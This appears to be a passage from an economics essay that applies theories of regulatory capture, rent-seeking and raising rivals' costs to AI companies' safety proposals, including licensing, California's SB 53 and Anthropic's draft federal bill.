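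Suppose two identical firms each earn 400, and either would earn 900 if it had the market to itself. If a rule costs each of them slightly more than 400, they cannot both stay. If one leaves, the other earns almost 500, more than it did before the rule. The firm that wants the rule risks being the one to leave. Hviid and Olczak argue that asking for such a cost makes sense only for a firm that means to stay, and that its rival will realise this. Their argument relies heavily on one firm's reading of another, but the result shows that a rule can harm competition even when it costs every firm the same.

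Salop and colleagues add two cautions about what their condition can prove. First, if a rule could not plausibly have raised an industry's profits in this way, rent-seeking by the industry can't explain it, but that doesn't show that the rule serves the public. Legislators may have made a mistake. Second, a rule can create rents and benefit consumers at the same time. Law's history describes how producers in the late nineteenth century could adulterate maple syrup with cheap glucose without buyers noticing. A law that requires accurate labels helps both the people who want real syrup and the companies that make it. So a company's support for a rule, or even its profit from one, is weak evidence that the rule is bad.

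### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's theory concerns rules that have both kinds of supporter. Before writing about it, he reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government, expecting to teach regulators some economics and save companies money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

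Yandle's original example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, rather than Prohibition, which Andreessen used. The closures gave bootleggers a day without legal competition. This example matters because the laws restricted selling, not drinking, and bootleggers would never support a ban on Sunday drinking, as Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). Bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while Baptists may care more about the principle behind it. Bootleggers can also rely on the Baptists to make sure the authorities enforce the law.

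Finding the bootleggers therefore requires reading the details of a rule. In 1977 Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment for cleaning its smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. A limit on emissions would have let a plant comply by switching to low-sulphur coal from the western states. The scrubber rule removed much of the reason to switch, and Yandle reports that both eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups welcomed it.

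Yandle's example of the northern spotted owl comes close to the arithmetic above. In the early 1990s courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging to protect the bird. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose sharply and its quarterly profit increased 81 per cent to $86.6 million. The company had employed biologists to look for owl habitat outside its own land, which suggests that its gain wasn't only luck, but Yandle doesn't show that their work caused the closures.

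The bootleggers and Baptists theory is more useful for deciding where to look than for proving anything. Yandle wrote that people who understand it see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere, which is a good reason to remember Noll's warning about looking for winners. The theory also can't settle whether a rule is worth having, because the Baptists may be right about the harm.

### Companies that fought rules they could have gained from

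American drug law casts doubt on the assumption that large companies want strict regulation. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 it required them to show that the drug worked as well. The first law followed the deaths of more than 100 people in 1937 who had taken Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. The second came after thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies in Europe.

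Rules like these should favour companies that already have approved products and the staff to run trials, and there is some evidence that they did. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how federal drug regulation had affected American companies, using trends in Britain as a comparison. The research productivity of smaller firms fell drastically. That of the largest firms fell only moderately, and they apparently gained more in sales from the reduced competition than they lost. Yet Carpenter wrote in ProMarket that the incumbents who stood to benefit most had fought both laws "tooth and nail".

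The 1938 case is weaker evidence than it seems. Law notes that the earlier bills did not require approval before sale, which Congress added only after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. For most of the five years that Congress spent on the bills, companies were fighting other provisions, because the one most likely to keep out newcomers had not yet been added.

Some companies did expect to gain from stricter standards, but Cavers wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that they feared the new burdens more than they valued the benefits. He thought important parts of the industry would have supported a considerably milder bill. He had helped draft the original bill and admitted he was a biased judge, but his account fits the condition set out by Salop and colleagues. A company that expects its own costs to rise by more than its prices has good reason to oppose a rule, no matter how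 much the rule would hurt its competitors.

The opposition in 1962 is harder to explain, because the law already required approval before sale and Congress was making that requirement stricter. Perhaps the companies didn't foresee the benefits. The costs of proving that a drug worked were easy to predict, while Thomas's estimate of the gains came 28 years later. By the 1970s some drug makers had evidently learned to use regulation against competitors. Hviid and Olczak cite the economist Sharon Oster's example of brand-name manufacturers lobbying in that decade for rules that would disadvantage makers of cheaper generic drugs. Companies in one industry can fight some rules and seek others, so their general attitude to regulation is weak evidence about any particular proposal.

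### How the three terms fit together

Rent-seeking is an activity, raising rivals' costs is a means of making money, and capture is a result. An importer who bribes an official for a licence is seeking a rent, even if the official takes the money and gives the licence to someone else. The coal companies' wage agreement raised rivals' costs without help from the state. An oil company that persuades an agency to stop inspecting rigs properly may have captured the agency, but its competitors' costs will probably fall along with its own.

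A company can also use regulation to raise its rivals' costs without controlling the regulator. Salop and colleagues describe a completely captured authority, which adopts any rule that benefits the favoured group, but also one that responds to whichever group of producers is prepared to spend the most on lobbying, research and lawsuits.

Salop and colleagues give an example in which a group can propose either of two rules. One would bring it 100 and cost its competitors 80, while the other would bring it 90 and cost them 50. If the authority is captured, the group will choose the first rule and keep the 100. If the group has to outspend its competitors, it will choose the second, because 90 minus 50 is more than 100 minus 80. Competitors are better off when the group has to outspend them, but consumers may not be. The example assumes that consumers are too hard to organise to take part,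 so the authority ignores their losses. People who use "capture" in the broad sense could reasonably apply it to both kinds of authority.

The three terms can also describe different parts of the same case, as they do in the R Street Institute essay on AI. To show that all three apply to a company's conduct, a critic would have to meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture and show that the rule raised the company's profits by burdening its competitors.

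The margarine law of 1886 is close to such a case. Dairy producers wanted it, it raised the costs of a competing product, and Congress passed it. The law may have partly served the public interest, because it also made manufacturers stamp their margarine, which helped shoppers who might otherwise have mistaken it for butter. The law's tax on margarine is much harder to defend, because it raised the price of a cheap food even for people who knew exactly what they were buying.

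## Would the companies' safety proposals raise rivals' costs?

A rule that burdens competitors is profitable for a company only if it raises prices by more than it raises the company's own average cost. Whether an AI proposal meets this condition depends on whom the rule covers, who pays, whether customers could go elsewhere, and what the company asking for it would give up.

### A licence to build large models

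Of the companies' proposals, the licence that Altman suggested to senators in 2023 comes closest to the control over entry that Stigler thought every industry wanted. A newcomer would have had to pay to apply, and probably wait, before earning anything. OpenAI would have had to apply too, but it already had a product, customers and people who knew how to test models.

The licence could have raised prices only if it had kept out someone who would otherwise have undercut OpenAI. Google and Anthropic would presumably have got licences and gone on competing, and the cost of training already deterred most other companies. The licence was more likely to have kept out open-weight models. A company can't charge much more for its model if customers can download a similar one for free, so a licensing rule that stopped such releases could have been valuable to OpenAI. Altman said that regulators should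 leave models below a threshold alone, but the proposal didn't specify the threshold, and whether the rule would have stopped competing open-weight releases depends on where it was set.

OpenAI would also have taken a risk, because the agency could have revoked its licence. But the accusation is strongest here, because a licensing requirement can keep a competitor out of the market altogether.

### California's SB 53

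SB 53 covers far fewer companies than its critics tend to imply. The statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers of such models that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A company that trains such a model but earns less has lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

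A training run at the compute threshold of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million, more than all but a very few start-ups spend on one model. The run would take about 69 million chip-hours, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

The exemption largely defeats the claim that Anthropic backed SB 53 to crush small competitors. An exempt company pays nothing to comply, so the law gives it no reason to raise its prices or leave the market. Anthropic pays to comply and gets nothing in return, as in the last row of the table in the previous section.

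SB 53 could still raise the costs of Anthropic's large rivals. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and that without it, labs might be tempted to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. A company that already discloses a lot therefore gains when the law stops its rivals from saving money by disclosing less. This is the kind of standard Salop and Scheffman describe, which costs its sponsor almost nothing. But the sums are small, since the law mostly requires documents and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Such costs seem unlikely to change what a company with $500 million in revenue charges its customers.

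### Amodei's 2026 proposals

The proposals in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) go much further. Their wording appears in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They differ in who would bear the cost:

| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost | Possible effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
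| Risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally | Companies that don't already do them | Small, unless the rule covers small developers |
| Mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license | Companies new to such testing | Larger if queues delay new competitors |
| Outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access | Labs that don't already have them | Small |
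| Government power to block training or release | Labs with the most dangerous models | Large if the government blocks a cheaper competitor |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one | The labs that are furthest ahead | Slower improvement for customers |

The first three are mostly fixed costs, and Sacks is right that large labs can absorb them more easily. Suppose they come to $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a lab that takes in $20 billion, and 3.3 per cent for one that takes in $600 million. The large lab would break even if its prices rose by 0.1 per cent. Anthropic might pay even less than in this example, because it committed to embedded evaluators in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

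But fixed costs like these would raise prices only if they drove out a competitor or discouraged one from entering. Critics therefore need to name companies that could compete at the frontier but would give up because of an audit.

The wait is a different kind of burden because it would normally stop the leading lab first. It applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and rivals could use the time to catch up. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, though he calls this figure highly uncertain. A lab that wanted only to burden smaller rivals would be unlikely to choose a rule that held back its own best model.

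### Where to draw the line

The dispute over thresholds concerns a draft federal bill as much as the essays. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, that never mentions Anthropic. The company has since confirmed that the draft is its own. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said it had turned its policy ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

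The draft sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Sacks wrote in October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). By late November he was saying that the threshold was about a hundredth of the computation used for leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

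He has a good point about computation, because a fixed legal threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. On the assumptions used above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, while a run of 10^27 costs about $1.4 billion. If the price of computing halved every two years, the smaller run would cost less than $2 million after six years.

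But the draft also has a $500 million revenue test, and Rijo says its main duties fall on the biggest labs. If the test works as it does in California, a start-up could cross the compute threshold and still avoid most of the cost. Sacks should worry instead about established software firms with large revenues and modest models of their own.

His complaint about small custom models raises a harder problem. The draft counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model). A small company that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model might therefore have a "frontier model", depending on whom the law treats as having trained it. Congress should settle this, and could do so in one sentence. There is also a case against exempting every small model, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that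 people can download and strip of their safeguards.

Defenders reply that regulators can update thresholds. Anthropic asked for this when it endorsed SB 53, but its stated worry was that a threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, and a year later its own draft set a lower one. Start-ups therefore can't rely on updates to protect them, because an agency could lower the threshold and cover more of them. A threshold that rose with the computation used by the leading models would answer Sacks better, but it would also let a model escape regulation once the leading models used more computation, even if it was as dangerous as before.

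### Slowing down together

Sacks also objects that the labs don't need a law. He wrote in September that they could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The companies answer that any lab slowing down alone loses ground to its rivals.

An example shows why both sides have a point. Suppose two labs equally share a market worth 100. If both race, each spends 30 on research and earns 20. If both slow down, each spends 10 and earns 40. If only one slows down, its share falls to 20 and it earns 10, while its rival takes 80 and earns 50. Each lab earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so neither will slow down unless both are forced to. But a law that slows them both also doubles their profits from 20 to 40, so a cartel would want the same law.

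Amodei came close to conceding this in the first essay, where he argued that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is better evidence for Sacks than anything about audits. But nobody's costs rise in the example, so it isn't evidence of raising rivals' costs. The labs gain by competing less, and their customers wait longer for better models. A small lab that the law didn't cover would benefit, since it could catch up.

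Sacks told the labs to agree among themselves and to stop asking for an antitrust exemption, but antitrust law makes such agreements between competitors risky. A lab can still act alone, and Anthropic has done so to a limited extent. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants from Congress gives some idea of how much a lab is willing to do without its rivals.

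Sacks would rather rely on product liability, and accused the labs of wanting an approval process that would replace it. But in a passage of his second essay quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. A company trying to avoid liability would probably have asked for that protection.

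### Motive

None of this establishes why the companies want these rules. Sacks himself conceded in March 2026 that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological, and some of the evidence fits that. Anthropic supported SB 53 although it was unlikely to profit from it. The wait would also slow its own research. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic as an advocate of stricter safety rules, thinks this is true only some of the time.

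Costly behaviour can also be good for business. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the second essay. Investors may have expected the proposals to help the company, or they may not have expected Congress to pass them. The shares had been volatile since they were first sold in November, so one morning's trading is very weak evidence for either explanation.

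The draft bill suggests a third motive, self-protection. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reads the bill as the work of a company that the executive branch has targeted and that now fears enforcement against itself. Self-protection explains the draft better than a wish to crush start-ups does, because most of the bill's unusual provisions limit what the government could do to a large lab.

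A rule can be good even if the companies proposing it have purely selfish motives. Suppose a testing rule costs the labs $1 million and lets them charge their customers $3 million more, so that they gain $2 million. If the tests prevent $5 million of harm to the public, the public gains $2 million, and the labs' profit is no reason to reject the rule. If the tests prevent only $2 million of harm, the public loses $1 million and the critics are right. The disagreement is then about how dangerous the models are, which the companies' motives can't settle.

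### What would count as capture

The proposals could lead to capture in the narrow sense if the labs gained control over the people who judge them. Anthropic's draft could allow this in several ways. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would require outside evaluations every 180 days and let labs pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Even with that condition, if a lab can also choose its evaluator, it could hire a more agreeable one six months later.

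Hashim adds that evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or any standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Start-ups could buy these cheap, lenient audits too, so the audits would do little to raise rivals' costs, but they could make oversight useless. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in Congress in July, would set standards for evaluators, and Amodei's second essay also calls for licensed evaluators.

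The embedded evaluators raise a similar problem. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors answer to a public agency. An evaluator that a lab invites in, and could presumably ask to leave, is in a weaker position. Doubts about METR's independence would matter much less if a government body appointed the evaluators, paid them from a levy on all the labs and rotated them regularly.

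Labs could also capture an agency by writing the standards it adopts. The draft avoids this risk because it would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department's judgement and would have to consider the harm to the developer. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Labs would gain little by capturing an agency with so little power. The agency in Amodei's second essay could lengthen the waiting period at its discretion, which would make it more useful but also give labs more reason to capture it.

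Noah's warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI applies most directly to drafting the law. Congressional offices asked Anthropic what its ideas would look like as a bill, and the company supplied the text. This is ordinary lobbying, but it would become capture in the broad sense if Congress enacted the text against the public interest. So far outsiders have been able to push back. Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

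### Lobbying against rules

Accusations of capture usually leave out the companies' efforts to prevent or weaken regulation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the AI Act, a year before Altman asked the Senate for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed. Anthropic asked for amendments that would have limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and later complained of the bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws.

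The profit condition helps explain why companies oppose rules. A company that blocks a rule saves its own compliance costs whatever happens to prices, although it may miss a chance to hurt its rivals. Lobbying against rules should therefore be more common than lobbying for them. Drug companies, for example, fought the laws of 1938 and 1962.

Some critics use the term "reverse regulatory capture" for companies using their influence, and sometimes the accusation of capture itself, to keep the government from regulating them. It is the same idea as Carpenter and Moss's corrosive capture, and it needs the same proof. A company that opposes a badly written law may be helping the public, and a bill's failure doesn't show that lobbying was the cause.

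Anthropic's draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier safety, including SB 53, which the company had endorsed a year earlier. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. If Anthropic's next draft follows his essay, large labs will face more rules and less certainty about them, which would be an odd goal for a company trying to protect its profits.
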